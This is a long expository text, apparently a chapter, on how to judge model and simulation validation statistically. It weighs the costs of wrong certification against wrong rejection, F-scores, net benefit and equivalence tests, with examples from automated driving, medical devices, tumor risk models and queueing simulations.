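The count of only one failure depends on a lenient rule. Riedmaier and colleagues counted a scenario as a pass if at least half of its runs passed, so a car could touch the line in one run out of two and still pass, though it would hardly be safe. They note that a stricter rule would add failures on the road.

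To measure wrong passes properly, researchers need many scenarios in which the right answer is "fail". Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Non-deterministic model validation methodology for simulation-based safety assessment of automated vehicles*, compared approval decisions with known correct answers and found that the method identified a systematic simulation error across several scenarios. According to the documentation of Riedmaier's software, *VVUQ Framework*, the study compared two simulations with deliberately injected faults. This design makes the correct answers easy to obtain, but it doesn't show how well the method handles faults nobody thought to inject.

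Riedmaier and colleagues ignored the upper edge, although the simulation is so pessimistic that a correction in the car's favor could recover some of the wrongly failed scenarios. If that correction were too large in a new scenario, it would turn a harmless error into a dangerous one. They instead passed the results to the simulation's developers so that the developers could reduce the error itself, which should improve recall without that risk.

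A pessimistic simulation can also be dangerous when engineers use it to compare two systems. Suppose they want to know whether a new lane-keeping assistant is at least as safe as the old one, and the simulation underestimates the safety of only the old one. The new assistant will then look safer relative to the old one than it really is.

### Inaccurate but harmless

A model can also be far off in the dangerous direction and still lead to the right decision if the safety limit is far enough away. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* (Hariharan, D'Souza and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a formal check for medical devices. Its example is a simulation of fluid flowing through a narrow nozzle, similar to the passages in catheters and syringes. Layers of fluid that slide past each other too fast create shear stress that can tear red blood cells apart. The simulation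 has to show whether the stress stays below the level that damages the cells.

The check compares two distances. The error, *E*, is the distance between the simulated and measured stress. The proximity, as the paper calls it, is the distance *Ω* between the simulated stress and the safety limit. The model passes if *E* is smaller than *Ω* and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. If we leave out the uncertainties and the simulated stress is below the limit, the measured stress can be at most *E* higher. Since *E* is less than *Ω*, the measured stress must be below the limit too.

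Hariharan and colleagues tested the nozzle at two flow rates. The model passed at the slower rate, even though its peak stress was off by about 33%, because neither the simulated nor the measured stress exceeded 60 pascals, well short of the 100 or more that damages cells. At the faster rate the peak error was smaller, about 20%, but the model did not pass because the measured peak was around 110 pascals, close enough to the limit for the confidence intervals to overlap. A conventional test for a difference between simulation and measurement would not have validated the model at either rate, because it found significant differences at several points in both cases.

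A model that fails this way isn't necessarily bad. At one location in the nozzle, the intervals would have separated with more than eight samples instead of five. But Hariharan and colleagues say that no practical number of samples would be enough very close to the limit, and they suggest other evidence there, such as tests in living subjects.

Unlike the lane-keeping rule, this check ignores the direction of the error. Suppose the limit is 100 pascals, leaving uncertainties aside. If the simulation predicts 50 and the measurement is 90, the error is 40 and the prediction is 50 below the limit, so the model passes. If the simulation predicts 90 and the measurement is 50, the error is still 40 but the prediction is only 10 below the limit, so the model fails. The check accepts the optimistic model and rejects the pessimistic one, although both correctly predict that the stress stays below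 the limit. Counting only errors in the dangerous direction would pass both models, but anyone who certified the first should know that the measured stress is only 10 pascals below the limit.

The FDA lists the method in its catalog of tools for assessing devices but warns that, used alone, the method may classify an inaccurate model as valid because the errors are harmless. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the certificate covers. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, follow Balci in judging a simulation only against its intended purpose. On that view, accepting the slow-flow model is correct, because its errors are within the tolerance for deciding whether the flow damages blood cells.

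Accepting a model with a large but harmless error becomes a wrong certification when someone uses the model for another purpose. The slow-flow simulation misplaced the point where the flow rejoins the wall, so Hariharan and colleagues caution that it may not be valid for predicting blood clots. The safety limit could also be wrong. Published limits for cell damage range from 100 to 5,000 pascals, depending on how long the cells are exposed, and a predicted stress well below one limit may exceed another. The FDA recommends combining the method with other forms of verification, which makes sense because a large harmless error is often the first sign of a fault that will matter in other uses.

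### When a fast simulator passes a scenario

Driving simulators raise the same issue on a larger scale, because testers often use a fast, simple simulator so that they can run a slow, detailed one less often. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both kinds, using two automated driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The fast simulators simplify how the car senses its surroundings or how it moves. Testers lose time when the fast simulator reports a failure that the detailed one doesn't confirm, but they miss a hazard when it passes a scenario that would fail in the detailed one.

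The paper's text says that missed failures were much more common than false alarms, but figures in a footnote imply the opposite. For one driving system, according to the footnote, the detailed simulator confirmed 6.5% of the failures that the fast simulator reported, and the fast simulator reported 11.3% of the failures that the detailed one did. In 1.7% of scenarios, both simulators reported a failure. The fast simulator therefore reported failures in 1.7/0.065, or about 26%, of scenarios, so about 24% of scenarios were false alarms. The detailed simulator reported failures in 1.7/0.113, or about 15%, of scenarios, so about 13% were missed failures. The same calculation for the other system completes the table.

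| Share of scenarios | System with 62% agreement | System with 78.5% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 60.5% | 76.8% |
| Fast passes, detailed fails | 13.3% | 5.0% |
| Fast fails, detailed passes | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| Both fail | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Precision of a fast pass | 81.9% | 93.9% |
| Base rate of detailed passes | 85.0% | 93.3% |

The columns have no names because the paper also seems to have swapped the two systems. Its text gives 78.5% agreement for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but the figures in its footnote yield the reverse.

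For both systems, a pass in the fast simulator is almost no help in predicting the result in the detailed one. For the first system, the fast simulator's precision is below the base rate, so a scenario that passes is slightly more likely to fail in the detailed simulator than one picked at random. For the second, precision is only about half a percentage point above the base rate. This holds even if the text is right and the two kinds of disagreement are swapped in the footnote. Precision would then be 71.3% against a base rate of 73.9% for the first system, and 82.3% against 81.8% for the second. But missed failures would make up 29% and 18% of all fast passes, instead of 18% and 6%.

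Sorokin and colleagues chose the scenarios partly by searching for failures, so these figures don't apply to ordinary traffic. The detailed simulator may also have its own errors.

SimFusion handles the problem by predicting where the simulators will agree. A classifier, trained on scenarios run in both, sends a new scenario to the fast simulator only if it predicts agreement with enough confidence. In a fixed testing time, this approach found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of the detailed simulator.

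That is an impressive way to find faults, but certifying a car is a different use. Sorokin and colleagues confirmed every reported failure in the detailed simulator, which removes false alarms. Scenarios that pass in the fast simulator normally aren't checked again, so any failures it misses go undetected. When they reran a sample of these passes, 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% in the FrenetiX scenario. Anyone using such a system to approve a car should rerun passes as well as failures.

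### Tests that are too hard or too easy

Even with a perfect simulator, badly chosen tests can produce both errors. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue that many methods reject sound driving software by putting it in situations that no car could handle. The tool AV-Fuzzer, for instance, steers surrounding vehicles to provoke accidents. In one analysis, the other vehicles were at fault in 151 of the 192 accidents it produced. An evaluator who blamed the tested car for all 192 would overstate its share almost fivefold.

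Li and colleagues would exclude cases in which other drivers break the rules, at least when testing normal operation. That exclusion is too broad for a final safety decision, because real drivers run stop signs and a good car can sometimes avoid them. It seems better to exclude a case only if no safe response was physically possible, regardless of who was to blame.

Tests that are too easy lead to wrong certifications. Li and colleagues describe a car joining a main road while another vehicle approaches the same point. Suppose both travel at the same constant speed and the danger zone extends 5 m either side of the merge point. They then collide only if their starting distances from that point differ by 10 m or less. If testers choose both distances at random between 0 and 100 m, a car that completely ignores other traffic would pass 81% of the tests and have about a one in eight chance of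 passing ten in a row.

Li and colleagues rule out such lucky passes by requiring tests that the car will fail unless it changes its speed. They also require that a safe response exist within the car's braking and acceleration limits, so that it doesn't fail unfairly. They meet both conditions with short scenarios in which the other vehicle has priority and obeys the rules, so the tested car has to give way.

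Running only the hardest of these tests would save effort, but testers may then approve a car that fails an ordinary one. Li and colleagues tried eight openly available autopilots, and for most of them, passing the hardest tests did not guarantee passing the easier ones.

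## Turning the cost ratio into a weight for precision and recall

If a wrong certification costs more than a wrong rejection, a checker should certify a model only when fairly sure that it is valid. The cost ratio determines how sure. Let *p* be the probability that the model is valid, given all the evidence. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong certification and *R* the cost of a wrong rejection, which here includes lost benefits as well as rework. Certifying costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, because it does harm only if the model is invalid. Rejecting costs *pR* on average. Certifying is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*)*C* < *pR*, which rearranges to

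*p* > *C* / (*C* + *R*)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the checker should certify any model that is more likely valid than not. If a wrong certification does 99 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, *p* has to exceed 0.99. For the pancreatic cancer drugs discussed earlier, where a wrong approval did about a tenth as much harm as a wrong rejection, the threshold is about 0.09.

In terms of odds, the rule is to certify a model if the odds that it is valid exceed the cost ratio. When half the submitted models are valid, a model certified by the check in the first worked example has odds of 19 to 1 of being valid, which is too low for a cost ratio of 99. Out of 1,000 models, that check wrongly certifies 25 and wrongly rejects 25. If a wrong rejection costs one unit, these errors cost 25 × 99 + 25 = 2,500 units, five times the 500 units it would cost to reject all 1,000 models without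 checking them.

### The probability has to be calibrated

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the models given a 99% chance of being valid really are valid. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong with ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and experts often recommend advanced surgery when the estimated risk is at least 10%. That threshold implies that treating a malignant tumor as benign, the counterpart of wrongly certifying a model, is nine times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery.

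In a test on 894 women, 434 had malignant tumors, 23% more than ADNEX predicted. The true odds of malignancy were on average a little over twice the estimated odds, so an estimated risk of 10% meant a true risk of roughly 20%. A surgeon who applied the 10% threshold to these estimates would in effect treat a missed cancer as only four times as bad as unnecessary surgery. At the intended ratio of nine, total harm in these data was lowest with a cutoff of 6% estimated risk.

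A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the women in the same order, so any score based only on ranking would not change. But no woman's estimate would reach 10%, and the surgeons would miss every cancer.

High cost ratios make calibration harder to confirm. A certifier with a ratio of 99 has to distinguish a 99% chance of validity from a 98% chance, which justifies certification only at ratios up to 49. Among 100 past models, that is the difference between one failure and two, and few certifiers know the true status of anywhere near 100 comparable models. With so few models, a stated probability of 99% is largely a judgment, and the certifier should say so.

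### Why a precision target is a different rule

The cost threshold requires *p* to exceed 0.99 for each certified model. A precision target of 99% is a weaker requirement because precision is an average over all certified models, so some of them could still have *p* below 0.99.

Suppose a checker certifies 100 models. The evidence is conclusive for 95 of them, and the other five each have a 0.80 probability of being valid. We expect 95 + 4 = 99 to be valid, so the precision is 99% and the checker meets the target. With a cost ratio of 99, though, the checker should have rejected all five doubtful models. Certifying them produces one wrong certification on average, at a cost of 99 units, while rejecting them would produce an average of four wrong rejections, at a total cost of 4 units.

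The 95 easy cases hide the five bad decisions. A checker who tries to certify as many models as possible while meeting the target will make such decisions on purpose, adding doubtful models until the average falls to 99%. Developers can also exploit this by submitting many obviously valid models to make room for a few doubtful ones.

If every certified model has a probability above 0.99 of being valid, the average must also be above 0.99, so a checker who follows the cost threshold will meet the precision target, apart from chance variation. Precision below the target therefore shows that something is wrong, but a checker can meet the target and still have issued some unjustified certificates. Detecting this requires checking how many of the models that only just passed were valid.

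### What an F-score assumes

Many researchers combine precision and recall into a single number, the F-score. Its general form has a parameter β, which sets how much recall matters:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Replacing precision and recall with the counts from the two-by-two table gives

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

In the Fβ score, a wrong rejection (FN) weighs β² times as much as a wrong certification (FP). The common F1 score weights the two errors equally. F0.5, which people often choose when they care more about precision, weights a wrong certification only four times as much as a wrong rejection. To match a cost ratio of 100, β has to be 0.1.

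| Cost ratio | Certify if *p* exceeds | Matching β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

Safety monitors often use a β above 1 because their positive class is the hazard. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) built a monitor that predicts whether a self-driving car or a taxiing aircraft will soon stray too far from its centerline. It forecasts a range of possible positions over the next three seconds and raises an alarm if a pessimistic value from that range breaks the safety limit. They scored it with F3 because a missed violation can lead to an accident, while a false alarm mainly causes inconvenience, such as an emergency stop or a delayed flight. With β set to 3, the score weights a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm.

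A weight of nine may be too low for some of these hazards. For a second requirement, which limited how far the aircraft's heading could be off, the best forecasting method missed 326 violations and raised 2,386 false alarms at one pessimistic setting. At the most pessimistic setting, it missed 154 and raised 4,809 false alarms. Moving to the most pessimistic setting therefore avoids one miss for every 14 extra false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm. But that setting has a lower F3 score, 0.774 compared with 0.785, so anyone who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad would pick the wrong setting by following F3.

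Even with the right β, an F-score does not measure expected cost. Van Calster and colleagues object that it ignores correct rejections. Suppose two checks each certify 90 valid models, reject 10 valid ones and certify 10 invalid ones. They have the same F-score even if the first rejects no invalid models and the second rejects 9,990. Van Calster and colleagues also note that the score is hard to interpret and changes if someone swaps the positive and negative labels.

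A short calculation shows how an F-score can mislead a certifier. The denominator of the second formula equals the number of models certified plus β² times the number really valid. Certifying one more model, with probability *p* of being valid, adds 1 to the denominator and on average (1 + β²)*p* to the numerator. This raises the score whenever *p* is greater than F<sub>β</sub>/(1 + β²). If β matches the cost ratio, 1/(1 + β²) is the same as *C*/(*C* + *R*), so the cutoff that maximizes the score is

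best cutoff for F<sub>β</sub> = (best achievable F<sub>β</sub>) × *C* / (*C* + *R*)

The two cutoffs agree only if a perfect score is possible. With a cost ratio of 100 and a best achievable score of 0.8, maximizing the F-score means certifying any model with a probability above about 0.79. That cutoff suits a cost ratio of just under 4, so most of the caution β was meant to add is lost.

The error is always to predict the positive class too often. Maximizing the F-score therefore leads to too many certificates when that class is "valid" and too many alarms, the safer mistake, when it is "violation", as in the driving monitor.

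*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, assessed 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should, on average, take its best value when the predicted probabilities are correct, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or account properly for the costs of errors. F1 was the only measure that met neither. ADNEX illustrates the first failure. When the researchers corrected its underestimated risks, F1 at the 10% threshold got worse, as did most of the other summary scores for classification. The corrected model caught more cancers but raised more false alarms. That trade is good if a missed cancer counts nine times as much as a false alarm, but F1 fell because it weights the two errors equally.

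Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit instead. For a validity check, it is

net benefit = (TP − FP × *C*/*R*) / *N*

where *N* is the number of models checked. Each wrong certification cancels as many correct ones as the cost ratio says it should. Rejecting everything has a net benefit of zero, so a negative value means the check does more harm than good. In the earlier batch of 1,000 models, half of them valid, the net benefit at a cost ratio of 10 is (475 − 250)/1,000, or 0.225. At a ratio of 99 it is −2.

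### Capping the wrong-certification rate

People who can't agree on a cost ratio may still agree on a limit for the more dangerous error. They can cap the wrong-certification rate, for instance at 1%, and choose the check with the highest recall within that cap. This is called the Neyman-Pearson approach. The checker scores a set of models known to be invalid, sets the cutoff so that at most 1% of them pass, and counts how many valid models pass at the same cutoff. The conventional 2.5% limit on approving ineffective drugs is a cap of this kind.

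The cap changes which check looks best, because a check can be accurate on average and poor at a strict cutoff. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found this with language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The models were generally more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning before answering than when they answered directly. With reasoning, one classifier trained for the task was right about 81% of the time and caught 77% of unsafe texts, but it also flagged 15% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the cutoff until it flagged no more than 1% of safe texts, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones, compared with 40.0% without reasoning.

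This happened because the model became more certain of its answer as it reasoned, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, the estimated probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. A stricter cutoff can't remove an error that has the same score as the clearest correct answers. Asking the models to state their confidence in words generally worked even worse, and on several sets of texts they caught nothing at the 1% limit.

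The pattern had exceptions. On questions about Covid-19, one model caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, and averaging the two scores raised the share caught to 79.2%. The models are now old, so the gap may be a different size in newer ones. Chegini and colleagues capped false alarms, which are the less dangerous error if the aim is to stop unsafe text. A safety certifier would instead cap the share of unsafe texts that pass as safe, and the two methods could rank differently under that cap. The study still shows that accuracy is a poor guide to performance under a strict cap, whichever error the cap limits.

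A cap on the wrong-certification rate ignores the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues criticize the similar demand that a test find at least 90% of cancers, because meeting it can require very different risk thresholds in different groups of patients. Validity checks have the same problem. With a recall of 95% and a cost ratio of 99, a certificate is worth acting on only if the wrong-certification rate is below 8.6% when nine models in ten are valid, below about 1% when half are, and below about 0.1% when one in ten is. A fixed cap of 1% would be needlessly strict in the first case and far too lenient in the last. A cap works best as a safeguard when the base rate is unknown.

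### Why recall needs a floor

A check that rejects every model is useless, even though its wrong-certification rate is zero and satisfies any cap. Its precision is undefined because it issues no certificates.

Real checks can come close to this without anyone noticing. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied mathematical proofs that a language classifier will always respond correctly, for example by recognizing every way of asking a chatbot whether it is human. The classifier turns each sentence into a point in a space with many dimensions, and a proof guarantees the same answer everywhere in a small region around a known sentence. Proofs are easier for smaller regions, but these may contain few or no other real sentences, in which case the guarantee is correct but covers almost nothing that users will type. Casadio and colleagues got better results by drawing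 each region around a sentence and several rewordings of it, which made the proofs easier and the regions more likely to include new sentences.

The opposite labeling leads to the same problem, because a car that reports an obstacle everywhere will never miss one. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, make this point about measures of safety alone and add a measure of reliability to penalize unnecessary interruptions.

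If the costs are known, net benefit determines the floor on recall. The check has to certify enough valid models to outweigh the costs of its wrong certifications and of the checking itself. If the costs aren't known, the certifier can set the floor by deciding how many good models the organization can tolerate losing. Sometimes no available check meets both the cap and the floor. Better evidence may then allow the checker to satisfy both, although it is tempting to relax the cap instead because the lost models are easy to see.

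### How regulators scale the evidence

Regulators seldom state a cost ratio, but some demand more evidence when an error would do more harm. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies this principle to AI models that produce evidence about drugs. It adapts V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for simulations of medical devices. The guidance rates a model's risk by combining model influence (how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be).

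In one of the guidance's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model is used alone to determine which trial participants can go home instead of staying in the hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high, so the risk is high. In the other example, an AI system checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A mistake could lead to wrong doses, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium. The FDA recommends stricter performance criteria for high-risk models and may ask for much more detail about how developers built and tested them.

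The two factors correspond roughly to the parts of *C*, which are the harm a wrong decision would do and the chance that a bad model leads to one. If a second test catches nine out of ten of the model's dangerous errors, *C* falls to a tenth of its value, so a cost ratio of 99 becomes 9.9 and the required probability falls from 0.99 to about 0.91. Adding an independent test can therefore justify certifying a model that would otherwise need much stronger evidence.

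However, the guidance has no counterpart to *R*. Its hospital example covers the participant who goes home and has a reaction, but not the many who might stay overnight unnecessarily. A high rating therefore means that more evidence is needed, but the guidance doesn't show how much would be enough. A medical review, *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, comes closer to a complete rule for one group of eye diseases. It allows more false alarms from tools that only monitor patients, but calls for much higher precision and a calculation of net benefit for models that recommend surgery.

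The FDA's guidance is not binding. In mid-2026 it was still a draft, according to Drug Discovery News. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

### When people dispute the cost ratio

Few people can say whether a wrong certification is 20 or 200 times as bad as a wrong rejection. It may be easier to ask how many valid models they would be willing to reject to keep one invalid model out of use. Doctors already make similar judgments: Van Calster and colleagues describe discussions about ADNEX among clinicians from several countries, where acceptable thresholds for advanced surgery ranged from a 5% to a 40% risk of cancer. A 5% threshold means treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as unnecessary surgery, while a 40% threshold means treating it as only 1.5 times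 as bad.

Clinicians at opposite ends of this wide range could agree to use the ADNEX model. The researchers calculated its net benefit at every threshold between 5% and 40%, and it was always higher than that of giving all the women advanced surgery or giving it to none. The clinicians would still disagree about a woman with an estimated risk of 20%, and her own view of the two errors may be the best way to settle that.

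A certifier can treat a disputed model in the same way. Suppose the developer puts the cost ratio at 20 and a group representing accident victims puts it at 200. Their thresholds for accepting the model are then about 0.952 and 0.995. If the model's probability of being valid is 0.998, both sides should accept it, and if it is 0.90, both should reject it. At 0.98, the developer should accept it and the victims' group should reject it. More evidence might move the probability out of the disputed range. The certifier could also keep a separate test that catches four out of five dangerous errors, which would reduce the higher ratio from 200 to 40 and its threshold to about 0.976. Both sides could then accept the model, provided the extra test doesn't cost more than the model is worth.

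Some disputes arise because one ratio has to cover errors with very different consequences. Missing a car on a collision course is far worse than missing one that is driving away, but standard precision and recall count both errors equally. Ceccarelli and Montecchi weighted each object by how far away it was, how close it would come and how soon, then used these weights to compare nine detection systems on recorded driving data. Under many settings, the weighted ranking differed from the standard one, so a buyer relying on the standard ranking could have chosen a system that was worse at detecting the objects most likely to cause a crash.

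## Who must prove what in a statistical test of validity

A small sample seldom provides enough evidence to overturn a null hypothesis, so the choice of null largely determines the result. The test tends to certify the model if the null is "the model is valid" and to reject it if the null is "the model is invalid".

Suppose a model counts as valid if it fails in at most 1% of uses, and a checker runs 20 trials on a model that fails in 5%. If the checker certifies every model that has no failures in its trials, this one has a 36% chance (0.95<sup>20</sup>) of being certified. The conventional test is more lenient. It takes "valid" as the null hypothesis and allows at most a 5% chance of rejecting a valid model. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 trials, so rejecting models for a single failure would exceed that limit. The test therefore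 requires at least two failures for rejection, and it certifies the invalid model 74% of the time.

If the null hypothesis is reversed, so that the model is presumed invalid, 20 trials are too few to certify any model, even a perfect one. A model that fails just over 1% of the time still has about an 82% chance of passing all 20, so passing them all is only weak evidence against the null.

### Too few data, or too many

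An example in *Lecture Notes on Acceptance Testing* (Ben-Haim, 2016) shows how a few extra measurements can change the verdict. A metal plate should be 1.36 units thick. Five measurements average 1.26, but they vary so much that a plate of the right thickness would produce a gap this large about 14% of the time. An inspector using the usual 5% cutoff would accept the plate. After eight measurements that probability is 1.4%, and after eleven it is below 0.2%, so the inspector would reject the same plate. A supplier who wanted the plate accepted would therefore benefit from stopping at five measurements.

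Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, object to validating models this way because a test with less power to detect a real difference is more likely to validate the model. A developer then gains from collecting less data. Robinson (2019), in *Testing Simulation Models Using Frequentist Statistics*, adds the opposite problem, that too much data can make a test reject a good model. With 10,000 measurements, Ben-Haim's inspector would reject a plate only 0.003 units too thin. No model matches reality exactly, so a test of exact agreement will reject every model once the sample is large enough.

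Replacing exact agreement with a tolerance solves the problem of having too much data, but the problem of having too little remains until someone also decides how often a borderline model should pass.

### The interval test step by step

The interval test of Sargent and colleagues makes both choices explicit. In their example, customers arrive at a single-server queue every ten minutes on average, and service takes five minutes on average. The simulation matches both averages but has too little variation in service times. Long services delay everyone behind them, so the simulation underestimates the average time a customer spends waiting and being served. The true average is 10 minutes in the simulation and 11.8 in the system it models.

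The checker first sets the tolerance, here a difference of at most 1 minute in either direction, then takes a small sample to see how much the results vary. Sargent and colleagues started with 10 observations of the system and 15 of the model, each an average over 750 customers.

The checker can use that variation to draw an operating characteristic curve, which gives the probability of accepting the model for every possible true difference. The curve is high near zero and falls as the difference grows. When the true difference is outside the tolerance, the curve's height is the model user's risk, the chance of accepting an invalid model. When the difference is inside the tolerance, 100% minus that height is the model builder's risk, the chance of rejecting a valid one.

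At the edge of the tolerance, the user's risk and the builder's risk add up to one. If the tolerance is one minute, a model that is 0.999 minutes off is valid and one that is 1.001 minutes off is invalid, but no practical test can tell them apart, so both have nearly the same chance of acceptance. Sargent and colleagues chose a user's risk of 0.40, so their test accepts a borderline model 40% of the time, and the builder's risk just inside the edge is 60%. More data reduce both risks away from the edge, but the checker still has to choose the chance of acceptance at the edge.

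The checker then compares the curves for several sample sizes and picks an affordable one. Sargent and colleagues settled on 15 system observations and 40 model observations. With these, the test accepts the model only if the observed difference is less than 0.907 minutes. The observed averages were 9.957 minutes for the model and 11.734 for the system, a difference of 1.777, so the test correctly rejected the model. When they widened the tolerance so that the model could be up to 2 minutes too low, they accepted it on the same data.

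Collecting 15 observations from a real queue with this arrival rate would take about 12 weeks of round-the-clock monitoring, whereas the 40 model observations take only computer time. But running the model more can't make up for a shortage of real data. With unlimited model runs, the standard error of the difference would fall only from 0.37 minutes to 0.32. *A Tutorial on the Operational Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub, 2016) says that there are often too few system data for any statistical test. This is one reason why people most commonly validate simulations by comparing graphs, which leaves the burden of proof up to the viewer.

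The procedure lets the checker choose the edge risk after the first sample, which in this example already showed a difference of 1.757 minutes. A checker under pressure to approve the model could then pick a more lenient value. Fixing the edge risk in advance, together with the tolerance, would be safer.

### Equivalence tests

Robinson and Froese recommend equivalence tests, which take "the model is unacceptable" as the null hypothesis and so put the burden of proof on the model. The usual version, two one-sided tests (TOST), splits that hypothesis into two claims: the model's predictions are too low by at least the tolerance, or they are too high by at least the tolerance. The checker tests each claim at the 5% level and certifies the model only if the data rule out both.

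Let *d* be the observed difference, *s* its standard error and *δ* the tolerance. In a large sample, the data rule out "too low" if *d* − 1.645*s* is above −*δ*, and "too high" if *d* + 1.645*s* is below *δ*. The model therefore passes if

|*d*| < *δ* − 1.645*s*

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside the tolerance. Each end of the interval leaves out 5%, and a model can't be too low and too high at once, so an invalid model has at most a 5% chance of passing. With less data, *s* is larger and the passing range is smaller. Once 1.645*s* exceeds *δ*, no model can pass, and this limit sets the minimum margin for simulations of human studies.

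The queueing example shows the drawback of the reversal. The table compares three rules for the same sample sizes and variance, with the standard error treated as known.

| Rule | Chance of certifying a model exactly 1 minute off | Largest observed difference that passes | Chance of certifying a perfect model | Chance of certifying the actual model, 1.8 minutes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null "valid", tested at 5% | 95% | about 1.6 minutes | over 99% | about a third |
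| Sargent and colleagues' choice | 40% | 0.91 minutes | about 98% | about 1% |
| Equivalence test at 5% | 5% | about 0.4 minutes | about 70% | under 0.1% |

Sargent and colleagues keep "valid" as the null hypothesis, but their test is much closer to an equivalence test than to the conventional one. The choice of null matters mainly because, by convention, the 5% limit applies to the chance of rejecting the null when it is true. A test's strictness can be judged by how often a borderline model would pass it.

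For the model in the example, switching from the second rule to the third gains little and rejects nearly 30% more perfect models. The gain is larger for near misses. A model that is 1.2 minutes off has about a 22% chance of passing under the second rule and less than 2% under the third. Whether this gain justifies rejecting more good models depends on how much worse a wrong certification is than a wrong rejection, and on how many submissions are near misses.

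A small sample can also fail to prove either claim. Cole and McBride (2004), in *Assessing impacts of dredge spoil disposal using equivalence tests*, studied reefs near a New Zealand port after a trial disposal of 47,000 cubic meters of sand. They compared marine life at six sites near the disposal area with six distant ones and counted a difference of half a standard deviation as important. The data could not reject either the hypothesis that there was no important difference or the hypothesis that there was one. A regulator would therefore have allowed the disposal if the rules required proof of hazard, but stopped it if they required proof of safety. Cole and McBride calculated that even if the sand had almost no effect, proving there was no important difference would take 60 sites in each group for about a 70% chance of success, or 80 for about 87%.

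Equivalence tests are much easier to run when the reference is a simulation. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, had AI agents build simulations of factories and compared each with a reference model, using 100 runs of both. The 90% interval had to lie within 5% for output and machine use, and within 15% for waiting times and stock. They calibrated the test so that a correct model would pass at least 95% of the time, which protects the builder as well as the user. In the main experiment, 30 of 243 attempts produced models that ran normally but gave wrong answers. In half of these, the agent had counted a worker as busy during breaks, which raised measured utilization from 0.88 to 0.94 while total output stayed correct. A simpler check that only built and ran the models caught none of the 30.

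But an equivalence test is reliable only if its reference is. Nine of the 30 failures came from a task that said demand "has doubled" although the starting model already included the increase. Every agent doubled demand again, and the test counted all nine models as invalid, though the instructions were arguably at fault.

A lenient tolerance can also let a useless model pass. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* suggests comparing the simulation with a reference that always predicts no effect. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points and a human study finds an effect of 2 points with a standard error of 1. The 90% interval for the reference's error then stays within about 4 points, so the reference passes without simulating anything. Running a trivial model like this through the test first would show that the tolerance is too lenient.

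Reversing the null doesn't always work. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves that, in the setting it studies, an equivalence test that wrongly declares agreement at most 5% of the time will also declare it at most 5% of the time when the agreement is real. Researchers can still detect some kinds of disagreement in that setting, and so can sometimes show that an observational study is wrong, but failing to find disagreement doesn't prove that the study is right.

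### The rule of three

When each trial ends in success or failure, the reversed test leads to a simple rule. If a model fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To keep the chance of wrongly certifying the model at 5% or less, the checker needs

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ −3.0, since ln 0.05 is close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* must be at least 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. The limit is about 1% after 300 such trials, but about 14% after the 20 trials in the first example.

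People easily misread the 95%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This limits the wrong-certification rate, but the chance that a certified model is valid also depends on the share of submitted models that are valid. Suppose valid models fail in 0.1% of trials, invalid ones fail in 1%, and one submission in ten is valid. Of the models that complete 300 trials without a failure, only about 63% are valid.

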